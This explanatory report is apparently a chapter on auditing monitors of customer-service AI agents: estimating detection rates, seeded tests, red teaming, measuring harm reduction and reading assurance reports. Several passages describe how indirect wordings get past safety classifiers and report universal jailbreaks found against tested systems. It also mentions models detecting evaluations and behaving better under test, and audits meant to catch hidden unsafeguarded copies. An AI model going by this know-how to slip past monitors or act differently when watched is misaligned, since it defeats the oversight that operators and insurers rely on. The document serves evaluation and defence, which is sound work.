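Reviewers make mistakes too, and when harm is rare, marking harmless conversations as harmful distorts the estimates most. If reviewers do this to one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will report about 10 false improper promises in the sample of 10,000, along with the 2 real ones. The estimated number of misses then rises from 200 to about 1,200, and the detection rate falls from 86% to 50%, even though the monitor is the same. Dobi and colleagues similarly warn that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules and reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations they count are false.

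Overlooking real promises has the opposite effect, making the vendor's result look better than it is. If the sample contained four improper promises and the reviewers overlooked two, they would still calculate 86%, when the right answer is 75%.

Replies wrongly marked as violations are quick to correct, because a second reviewer can reread the dozen marked conversations in less than an hour. Finding overlooked promises takes much longer, since they could be in any of the other 9,988. Reviewers should not know which conversations the monitor flagged, because that could sway their judgment of borderline replies either way.

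There is also a formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for removing known errors from the result:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Let *f* be the share of harmless conversations that reviewers wrongly mark as harmful, and let *r* now be the share of harmful ones that they recognise. If reviewers report 12 promises in 10,000 conversations, and *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 90%, the corrected number of misses is about 220 and the detection rate is 84%. But the detection rate would be 78% if *f* were 0.09%, and 92% if *f* were 0.11%. The auditor would need nearly 400,000 harmless conversations with known answers to measure *f* that precisely, so rereading is the better remedy when harm is this rare.

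Using a language model as the reviewer makes larger samples affordable. Pinterest cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% this way, and it adjusts the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, for the reason above. People still need to check the model's work. The AI Verify Foundation reports that a firm that tested an insurer's public chatbot found AI judges workable but unreliable without extra safeguards.

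Two researchers applying the same written policies to 2,000 Bluesky posts disagreed about 173 of them, and a third had to decide. How often reviewers disagree depends on how clear the rule is, so a rule about refunds should cause fewer disputes than one about rudeness. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that a confidence interval cannot reveal a misreading that everyone shares. If the vendor, the reviewers and the auditor all forget that the retailer's rule covers store credit, they will miss every improper offer of it.

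### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a known harmful case that the auditor places in the stream to see whether the monitor flags it. Since the auditor already knows the case is harmful, nobody has to search for harm, and it no longer matters how rare harm is. If the monitor flags 190 of 200 seeded promises, its detection rate for promises like these is 95%, with an interval from 91% to 98%.

A monitor may perform quite differently on real prompts than on test prompts, because detection can depend on how a request is worded. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and wrote three versions of each, from indirect to blunt. Language models and human annotators confirmed that the versions had the same intent. Karne then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3, the classifier from the attestation experiments, flagged 94% of the blunt requests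 and 15% of the indirect ones, so an auditor could honestly report either figure, depending on which version they tested.

A model also tends to refuse blunt requests by itself. The model in Karne's main experiments, Gemma-4-31B, answered only 12 of the 647 blunt requests but 340 of the indirect ones. A monitor adds little by flagging a request the model would have refused anyway. Of the 340 indirect requests the model answered, Llama Guard 3 caught 4%, and the best monitor caught 55%.

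The retailer's auditor faces a similar difficulty. If the auditor poses as a customer and demands a forbidden refund, the agent may refuse, which leaves the monitor nothing to catch. To test the monitor alone, the auditor needs the vendor's help to insert a prewritten bad reply between the agent and the monitor. Posing as a customer tests the agent and monitor together, which is closer to what the retailer cares about but does not give a detection rate for the monitor.

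Seeded cases should look like real ones. The retailer can base them on confirmed complaints and on the promises its reviewers found in unflagged traffic, and include typing errors, changes of subject and several languages. They will still represent only the kinds of failure that somebody has noticed. The auditor should keep the list of seeded conversations secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the monitor to them. The auditor must also make sure that nobody pays the refunds promised in these conversations or counts them among April's real cases.

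Results from public test sets are even weaker evidence. *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that such monitors' performance can vary substantially between test sets, types of attack and applications. Test sets can also be harder than real use. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6* documentation that error rates on one set do not represent average traffic, because it built the set from cases its models had handled badly. It also ran these tests without the safeguards its products use, so the results describe the model, not a monitor. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when researchers were testing them. If an agent behaves better during a test, the monitor has less misbehavior to catch.

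### What red teaming can measure

Red teaming means asking skilled people to get harmful behaviour past a system's defences. Their success proves that a weakness exists, but doesn't show how often customers will run into it. The retailer's improper promises may occur mostly when honest customers ask confusing questions, and a red team does not represent those customers. Red teaming is more useful against fraud, where somebody will look for the weakness on purpose.

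Testers usually report how much time and how many attempts they needed to succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of official tests and uses the time testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards. The testers found a way to bypass every system, though protection varied between companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests the monitors that leading AI companies use internally, and warned in November 2026 that one design choice in such tests can make the results misleading.

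A failed attack is informative only if the same attack would have worked on a weaker system. Kaur imagines a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. This team is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one, so a single failure is strong evidence that the system is safe. If the team broke 90% of both kinds, a failure would give no evidence either way. An insurer reading a red-team report should therefore ask which other systems the team has tested and how many it broke.

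Outside tests need not be expensive. The test of the insurer's chatbot used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the chatbot's source document, and 50,000 hostile ones. It took the testers about 38 hours and the insurer's staff about 8, and fees for commercial models came to less than £1,000. The testers also used their own computers, and designing the hostile questions took considerable effort.

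### Published figures for current monitors

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and did well on synthetic tests. Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer version on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so at most 0.05% of queries were false alarms. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

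That is the lowest rate among the four versions tested, but one case is weak evidence of an improvement. The previous generation had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average but, if attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. A red team's failure to find a weakness also doesn't prove that none exists. In the bounty programme for an intermediate version, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks.

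In a separate test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teaming. About 1.4% of attacks got past their best probe at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. They give no detection rate for live traffic. Requests for help with such weapons are presumably far rarer than improper refund promises, so applying the rule of three would require an enormous sample.

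| Monitor | Measured by | Test set | Share detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Cunningham and colleagues | 198,000 red-team attempts, and a month of live traffic | No rate given; one high-risk weakness found | At most 0.05% of live queries |
| Anthropic's probe alone | Cunningham and colleagues | About 7,000 red-team exchanges | All but about 1.4% | 0.1% of ordinary conversations |
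| Bluesky's moderation service | Singh and colleagues | 1,000 random posts | 22% | None in this sample |
| Llama Guard 3 | Karne | 647 requests, indirect and blunt | 15% and 94% | 1% of ordinary prompts |
| Qwen3Guard | Karne | The same | 40% and 99% | 1% |
| WildGuard | Karne | The same | 54% and 99% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Karne | The same | 59% and 76% | 1% |

A buyer cannot rank these monitors by the percentages, because the tests and the definitions of harm differ. Even a 1% false alarm rate would give the retailer about 10,000 false alarms a month, twice as many flags as its staff can read. The figures can also change quickly. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on different wordings of the same requests, it detected 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%.

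Only the Bluesky figure comes from outsiders who measured a deployed system on a random sample of its traffic. They could do this because Bluesky publishes its decisions. Pinterest samples its traffic every day but keeps the actual levels for sensitive policies confidential.

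## Showing that the monitor reduces harm

In April the monitor flagged an estimated 1,200 of the 1,400 improper refund promises, or 86%. An insurer cannot calculate from that figure how much money the monitor saved, because that depends on which promises it missed and whether anyone stopped the flagged ones in time.

### Counting cost instead of events

Some improper promises cost far more than others. Suppose that 300 of the 1,400 also contain bad financial advice. The agent tells a customer to buy a sofa on the retailer's instalment plan because a refund will cover the payments. The refund never comes, the customer falls behind, and the dispute costs 25 times as much as an ordinary improper promise. The monitor is worse at recognising these cases, and catches only 130 of them. In this table, an ordinary improper promise costs 1:

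| Type of reply | Number | Caught | Total cost | Cost of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise with bad financial advice | 300 | 130 | 7,500 | 3,250 |
| Other improper promise | 1,100 | 1,070 | 1,100 | 1,070 |
| All | 1,400 | 1,200 | 8,600 | 4,320 |

The monitor catches 86% of the promises but only about 50% of the cost (4,320 ÷ 8,600).

The second figure is also harder to measure. When the reviewers found two missed promises in a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, each represented about 100 misses among all unflagged conversations. If both were ordinary promises, the monitor would appear to catch 96% of the cost. That share would fall to 62% if one contained financial advice and to 46% if both did. The reviewers should therefore use weighted sampling again, this time favouring conversations that mention instalments or loans.

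Laboratory tests suggest that monitors can be least effective where agents are most dangerous. *RAIL Guard* (2026) compared AI agents with and without checks on their planned actions. Without checks, the agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs on average, but in 21.5% of system administration tasks. Full checking, which also made the agents revise unsafe plans, reduced the system administration rate only to 16.5%. These percentages measure how often agents acted unsafely, not the resulting losses, but a bad command from an administrator can delete a company's database.

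A company can take cost into account when it decides which flags staff should review. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule that a company should intervene when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of intervening. Suppose a staff review costs a tenth as much as an ordinary improper promise and always prevents the loss. The retailer should then review an ordinary reply if the chance that it is improper is above 10%. For a reply that may contain bad financial advice, the break-even chance is only 0.4%, so the retailer should set a much lower threshold for conversations about instalments.

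### Acting on a flag in time

Even the 50% figure holds only if every catch prevents the whole loss. If the monitor sent its flags to staff instead of blocking replies, and staff reached customers in time to prevent four-fifths of that loss, the share of the total loss avoided would drop to 40%.

Some of the best evidence on whether a monitor reduces harm comes from a tool that monitors people. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes. A red warning means a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how hard it was to make the warnings useful. When Penda tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already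 explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Later, heavy traffic slowed the system, and engineers had to rework it to answer within about three seconds.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the warnings and ran the tool silently for the rest. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so the visible warnings made little difference. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share fell to 20% among those who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could easily be chance, and 13% lower in the following seven weeks. Penda also improved the tool during the first month, so the larger reduction can't be attributed to coaching alone.

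*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same chain, in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A relying party should therefore ask what share of flags led to a change, and how soon.

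### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

The harm a monitor avoids is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the second amount directly, so the retailer has to estimate it from a comparison. It can choose between four designs:

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether harm changed once the monitor was on | Model updates, changing users, seasons, new policies |
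| Staggered rollout | Whether harm changed more where the monitor was on than where it was not yet on | Groups that were already drifting apart, or a local event |
| Randomised holdout | Whether the monitor caused the difference | Too few harmful events, or customers who appear in both groups |
| Shadow mode, in which the monitor scores replies but does not block them | What the monitor would have flagged, and what those replies went on to cost | Customers and staff may react to a block in ways nobody has seen yet |

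A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest test and the least reliable. Suppose the retailer switches the monitor on in February and complaints halve by March. Complaints may have fallen because the Christmas returns ended, or because the vendor updated the agent's model in the same weeks. Companies also tend to buy a monitor after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway.

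Misbehaviour rates can change substantially without any new monitor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four model releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, warn that updates to the models' standing instructions and other adjustments confound the comparison. A retailer comparing February with March faces the same confounding and has far less data.

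The retailer could stagger the rollout, turning the monitor on in one country at a time. If improper promises that reach customers fall from 1,400 to 300 per million in the first country, and from 1,400 to 1,200 in the countries without the monitor, the estimated reduction due to the monitor is 1,100 − 200 = 900 per million. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the rate would have changed by the same amount everywhere without the monitor. The retailer should randomize the order of countries, because a vendor that chose the order could start with a country where harm was about to fall.

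A randomised holdout removes most of these problems, since a model update or a Christmas rush affects both groups alike. The retailer's chat platform should make the random choice, because the vendor could assign the easy conversations to its monitor. The platform should also randomise by customer rather than by conversation. Otherwise the monitor might block a reply to a customer on Monday, and the same customer might get the promise on Tuesday. The groups mixed in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, where 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups and a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

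Even a careful holdout can understate the benefit. If engineers read the monitor's flags and improve the agent's instructions, customers in the holdout benefit too.

Shadow mode is a sensible first step for a company that has no monitor yet, since it removes no existing protection. It also lets the company follow each flagged reply and find out what harm it caused, which is impossible once the monitor blocks such replies. But a customer whose reply is blocked may rephrase the question and get the same promise in words the monitor misses, and the company can't use shadow mode to measure how often that happens.

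### How many conversations a comparison needs

Let *p*₁ be the rate of a rare outcome without the monitor and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of conversations needed in each of two equal groups is about:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose 10 conversations per million lead to a formal complaint about financial advice, and the monitor cuts that to 5:

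*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

The two groups together need 9.4 million conversations, which would take the retailer more than nine months to collect. The agent's model will probably change before then, and the retailer's claim covers only three months.

More frequent outcomes need far fewer conversations:

| Outcome | Per million without the monitor | Per million with it | Conversations in each group |
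|---|---|---|---|
| Improper promise reaches the customer | 1,400 | 200 | 8,700 |
| Bad financial advice reaches the customer | 300 | 170 | 218,000 |
| Formal complaint about financial advice | 10 | 5 | 4.7 million |

Reviewers would have to read the conversations to count the first two outcomes. At two minutes per conversation, the first test would take about 580 hours and the second about 14,500. Complaints can be counted without reading the conversations, but the retailer has to wait for them to arrive. The retailer can afford the first test, but it mostly counts low-cost promises, which the monitor is good at catching.

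A smaller holdout protects more customers at any one time but makes the experiment much longer. With 5% of traffic in the holdout, the complaints test needs about 3.2 million holdout conversations, which would take the retailer more than five years to collect.

The retailer can reduce the number of conversations it needs much further by letting the monitor score the holdout silently, as Penda did. Unflagged conversations are handled the same way in both groups, so they add only noise. Suppose the 5 complaints per million that the monitor prevents all come from conversations it flags. The retailer can then compare only the flagged conversations in each group, where the rate falls from 5 per million of all traffic in the holdout to zero in the protected group. The formula gives about 1.6 million conversations in each group, a third of the original number. Korom and colleagues also found that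 the benefit was concentrated in flagged cases. Diagnostic errors were 16% lower with the tool across all visits, but 32% lower in visits with a red warning about the diagnosis.

A staggered rollout usually needs more conversations than the formula gives, because conversations from the same country tend to resemble each other. If each group contains *m* conversations and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the retailer must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50,000 conversations per group, a correlation of 0.0001 multiplies the required number by about six.

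### When withholding protection would be wrong

A holdout of 4.7 million conversations would let through about 5,600 improper promises that the monitor would have caught, about 600 of them with bad financial advice. The retailer can honour a promised refund later, but it cannot easily undo months of missed payments. A holdout of 8,700 would let through about ten improper promises, perhaps one with bad advice. The smaller experiment seems acceptable if the retailer compensates those customers, but the larger one is hard to defend.

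The case against a holdout is strongest when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when there is already good evidence that the monitor prevents it. Nobody should measure a monitor's effect by switching it off if it catches replies that encourage suicide. Withholding a monitor is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps and the company would have introduced it gradually anyway. Penda's ethics committee did not require extra consent from patients, partly because the research did not change the care they would have received during the phased rollout. Penda also reviewed reports of patient harm throughout.

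If a full holdout would be wrong, the retailer can keep blocking financial advice for everyone and withhold the monitor only for small refunds. It can also compare replies that scored just below the threshold of 0.7 with those just above it. A reply that scores 0.69 is much like one that scores 0.71, but the monitor blocks only the second, so a difference in later complaints is probably due to the block. This comparison doesn't remove protection from anyone. However, the result applies only to borderline replies, and there may be too few of them to detect a difference.

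A study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests another way. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, then revised it if they wished after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site, who examined and treated the same patients, judged the plans without knowing which ones came after the feedback. The retailer's log likewise contains both the agent's draft and the reply the customer saw. Reviewers could judge the two in random order, which would show whether the monitor improved the replies. They would still have to estimate how much harm the bad drafts would have caused.

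The retailer could also replay old conversations, so that no customer sees the results. *RealHarm* (2025) ran documented failures of real AI products through ten moderation systems to find out how many incidents those systems would have prevented. But it counted a conversation as detected if a system flagged any message in it, even one that came after the damage. A replay should therefore count only flags that come early enough to stop the harm.

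Replays can also differ from live use. Williams and colleagues replayed earlier customer conversations through a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was 21 times too low. An error of that size would hide the effect of a monitor meant to halve harm.

### What motor insurance found

The clearest evidence that monitoring changes insured losses comes from drivers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large US motor insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their car for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and beeped at risky behaviour. A good record earned a further discount at renewal. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

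Monitored drivers had fewer accidents, but safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer. To separate the effect of monitoring from this self-selection, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to account for general trends. Volunteers filed 23% fewer liability claims (about 0.009 fewer per driver) in the six-month period with the device than afterwards. Since most drivers had the device for less than the full period, this implies a drop of about 30% while it was in use. As a check, they repeated the comparison between later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no such change.

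In the first six months, monitored drivers averaged about 0.014 fewer claims than comparable unmonitored drivers. The improvement of 0.009 accounts for 64% of that gap. The rest arose because the volunteers were already safer drivers, in ways the insurer's usual data did not capture. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the device would have overstated its effect by more than half.

The warning about volunteers applies to AI because a company that buys a good monitor probably also tests its agent more carefully and gives it fewer permissions. If monitored policyholders filed 30% fewer AI claims, and monitoring explained the same share of the difference as it did among drivers, it would account for a reduction of only about 19%. The true share could be quite different, so an insurer would have to measure it.

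The 30% figure does not carry over to AI agents. Drivers changed their own behaviour, knowing that a discount depended on it, and the study could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. With an AI agent, the company that runs it pays the premium. The company might fix bad instructions or remove risky permissions to lower that premium, but this is a different mechanism and nobody has measured it. Jin and Vasserman also warn that the effect is probably smaller among drivers who did not volunteer. They counted claims instead of adding up their cost because the cost varies too much from claim to claim. That variation would be a bigger problem for an insurer with only a few dozen AI claims, but counting claims would hide the difference between 86% and 50%.

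### Field evidence from AI systems

Penda's tool has had the most thorough tests of any AI monitor in everyday use, although it checks clinicians, not another AI system. The first study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, measured error reductions by having 108 independent physicians rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while language models' ratings showed a reduction of 19% to 22%. A vendor that uses a language model as the judge may therefore report a larger benefit than human experts would.

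Patients in the group with warnings did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

The later trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, made patients' health its main outcome and followed 9,691 patients of 103 randomly assigned clinicians. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Detecting modest changes in rarer outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays, might have required more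 than 100,000 patients.

For monitors of AI systems, the evidence shows detection but not reduced harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on a monitor that ran in shadow mode beside an existing set of rules for at least 11 days, while a group of AI agents made 30,204 tool calls. It correctly flagged 157 calls that the rules had let through and wrongly flagged 4 others. Most of the 157 involved an agent reading information and then sending it to someone outside the owner's trusted circle. The developer checked a sample of them, knowing what the monitor had decided, and judged them genuine. The calls had gone ahead, so someone could have traced any damage they did, but the paper reports no losses.

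Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a more disciplined test on one live system. The monitor looks for internal errors that an AI system has turned into plausible but false text. Wu set the rules for analysing the results before the monitor's flags could affect quality scores or alert a person, and promised not to present a period without flags as a success. The monitor then raised no flags in 12 days, so Wu reports that its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is undefined. There may have been no flags because engineers had been finding and fixing faults before they reached users.

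Wu also found that the monitor's new powers had no effect on their first day. The reports were labelled as if flags affected the scores, but the software added the flags only after preparing the text used for scoring. A before-and-after comparison would have counted that day as monitored. The retailer should therefore use a seeded test to confirm that blocking works before it starts counting. It should also agree on the analysis with the vendor in writing before either sees a result.

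Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring financial losses. They applied their rule for interventions to 1,000 recorded runs of AI coding agents and calculated that it would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But they estimated the losses using written rules and took the effect of an intervention from a preset customer profile. They had no real losses to use because no history of closed insurance claims for AI agents exists yet.

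No field experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a monitor on a deployed AI system reduced harm to customers or losses to the company running it. Practitioners know about the gap, and Rao and colleagues record repeated calls for guidance on field studies. Sample size need not prevent such an experiment. A vendor with ten customers of the retailer's size could finish the complaints test in a month, and an insurer could offer a lower premium for taking part.

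## Choosing the auditor and reading the report

The retailer's insurer is unlikely to read 47,000 conversations or recompute hashes itself. It will probably receive a report in which an auditor describes doing some of this work, or only a certificate. Either may be good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on what the auditor examined and who chose and paid them.

### How to read an assurance report

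Software buyers most often see a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes after examining a service company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is anything the company relies on to prevent or catch problems, such as a rule that only two named engineers may change the monitor's threshold.

For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. A Type 1 report dated 1 March, the first day of the retailer's claim, would show that the vendor had a sensible rule about the threshold that day, but not whether the vendor followed it from 2 March onwards.

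A Type 2 report on the retailer's vendor might include these entries:

| Part of the report | Example | What the relying party should check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The customer-service platform, English-language chats | Whether the monitor and all the retailer's traffic are included |
| Criteria | Security | Whether any criterion concerns what the monitor catches |
| Period | 1 March to 31 May | Whether it matches the period of the claim |
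| Tests | The auditor inspected the threshold on 25 days | Whether the auditor chose the days, and looked at the live system |
| Exceptions | On 2 of the 25 days, the threshold was 0.9 | What got through on those days, and on days the auditor did not check |
| Suppliers | Excludes the company that provides the monitor's model | Whether anyone has audited that company |
| Customers' duties | Customers review flagged replies within four hours | Whether the retailer does so |

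The criteria are the most important part of the report to read closely. SOC 2 has five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and only security is required. A vendor can therefore get a clean report for a monitor that detects nothing, as long as it keeps the monitor secure.

The report's description of each test also matters. "Inquired" means the auditor asked the staff a question, "inspected" means the auditor looked at a document or a setting, and "reperformed" means the auditor did the work again and compared the results. If the auditor only asked the vendor's engineers whether the monitor was on, the relying party is still trusting the vendor's word.

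Auditors test samples, so they can miss lapses even when the result is clean. If the threshold was wrong on three of the 92 days, a random sample of 25 days would miss all three 38% of the time. If two of the 25 sampled days show exceptions, the best guess is that the threshold was wrong on about seven of the 92 days. An auditor may still give a clean overall opinion if they judge such exceptions too minor to matter, so a reader who reads only the opinion page won't learn about them. If the auditor considers the problems serious, the opinion will be "qualified" (acceptable except for a stated problem) or "adverse" (the controls failed).

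Auditors also distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has done enough work to state a conclusion outright, for example that the monitor blocked at least 95% of improper refund promises. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim was false, which they could write after a few interviews and a look at the vendor's spreadsheet.

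SOC 2 reports cover controls, not figures like the retailer's 95%. The retailer could instead commission a report in which an auditor applies the written refund rule to a random sample of conversations and gives an opinion on that figure. This costs more because somebody has to read the conversations, but it addresses the insurer's question.

### What three AI certificates show about a monitor

Several organisations now certify AI systems or the companies behind them. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how a company manages its AI. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), focuses on the security of AI systems built on language models. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to AI agents.

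Trout and colleagues compared them, along with a voluntary NIST framework that offers no certificate. Three of the people who wrote the comparison, including Trout, work for AIUC. They acknowledge the conflict, and other contributors checked the section for accuracy and fairness without endorsing AIUC-1. Their findings, with the current versions, look like this for the retailer:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
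|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A company's management of AI | Security controls for AI systems | A particular agentic system |
| Version | 2023 edition | Launched in 2025; version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix | Release of 15 July 2026 |
| Revision | Probably about every five years | No known schedule | Every quarter |
| Treatment of invented answers | No mention; the company must define and document its own checks | A general control on invalid outputs | Specific safeguards and outside tests |
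| Performance benchmarks | None | None | Yes, tested quarterly |

The retailer would learn from an ISO certificate that the vendor has a process for deciding how to test its systems, but not whether the process led to a good monitor. The retailer can learn a little more by asking for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the rest.

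STAR for AI is more technically detailed, but a reader still has to look at each control to see what an auditor would do. The first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* requires a company to review its audit policies at least once a year, and the auditor must confirm that its procurement policies set out audit requirements for vendors. This would help the retailer by making it ask for an audit before buying the monitor, but it doesn't involve testing the monitor. The STAR programme also accepts self-assessments, so the retailer should find out whether an outsider did the checking.

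Only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on how well the system performs. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking how far a car travels before it stops rather than whether it has brakes. However, AIUC-1 tells a reader less about a monitor than that comparison suggests, because its requirements give no numerical pass marks. AIUC sent the full list of requirements and controls to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, in July 2026 as a supplement to its *Response to Consultation*. The list calls for outside tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, invented answers, unsafe tool calls and other risks. A relying party has to ask AIUC or the vendor which benchmarks the agent met and by what margin.

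Some of the controls most relevant to a monitoring claim are also optional. A vendor has to monitor its system's outputs across risk categories, or flag high-risk outputs for human review, only if those requirements are selected for its certification. Tamper-evident logs are among the measures a company "may" adopt. Other requirements call for filters that block harmful outputs, so a certified agent will usually have some protection, but not necessarily the monitor the vendor advertises.

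AIUC's response includes an example close to the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company shows an auditor that it restricts the agent to approved tools, caps its transactions and records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the results go into a report that also lists what the company fixed and what risk remains. This would be good evidence about the 30,000 refunds that the retailer's agent issues each month. But an improper refund promise is only text, so there is no tool call to restrict or record. The retailer would need the testers to include improper promises as a customer-defined risk, which AIUC-1 allows.

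Even then, the certificate might describe a different set-up from the retailer's. AIUC itself advises financial regulators that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly configured. The vendor may have passed with a simple demonstration policy, while the retailer's refund policy has a dozen exceptions.

Announcements of test results need the same care as any other clean sample. The legal AI company Harvey reports in *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* that its system passed more than 3,000 tests with "zero critical failures". By the rule of three, if those tests were a random sample of real use, which they are not, the system could still have a critical failure in one of every 1,000 conversations. At the retailer's volume, that would be 1,000 a month. The tests also covered 86 categories of risk. If they were spread evenly, each category had about 35 tests,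 enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 8% in that category. But the testers were trying to make the system fail, so passing is better evidence than it would be with ordinary questions. A client should ask what counted as critical and how many lesser failures there were.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and which tools and data to include. A buyer should therefore check that the agent, tools, model versions and data flows in the audit match those it will use. It should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. The standard changes every quarter, so the buyer also needs to know which release the auditor applied.

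Trout and colleagues expect American courts to decide whether a company was negligent by weighing the cost of further precautions against their benefit, so certification alone will almost never decide a case. They think the documents produced during certification will help the defence more than the certificate itself. That gives an insurer a reason to ask for the documents too.

### How much the auditor can see

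Two auditors can follow the same standard and deserve very different degrees of trust, because one saw the vendor's systems and the other saw a slide presentation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference explicit. They designed the levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, so the costs are far beyond what one retailer would pay, but the logic applies to any vendor. Each level adds to the access that the one below it provides:

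| Level | What the auditor can examine | Duration and rough cost | What the audit can detect | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the system from outside, with its filters on or off; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Obvious failures, and glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any intentional concealment |
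| 2, moderate | Parts of the system's internals, samples of test logs, records of past incidents and staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results picked because they looked good | Sophisticated fraud, hidden systems and problems outside the sample |
| 3, high | All models, any process and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
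| 4, very high | Hardware, facilities and tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including hidden copies without safeguards | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows about |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose and very uncertain estimates. When they published the proposal in January 2026, auditors had already carried out early level 1 pilots, and level 2 seemed achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They called level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought they might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, only if significant investment began soon.

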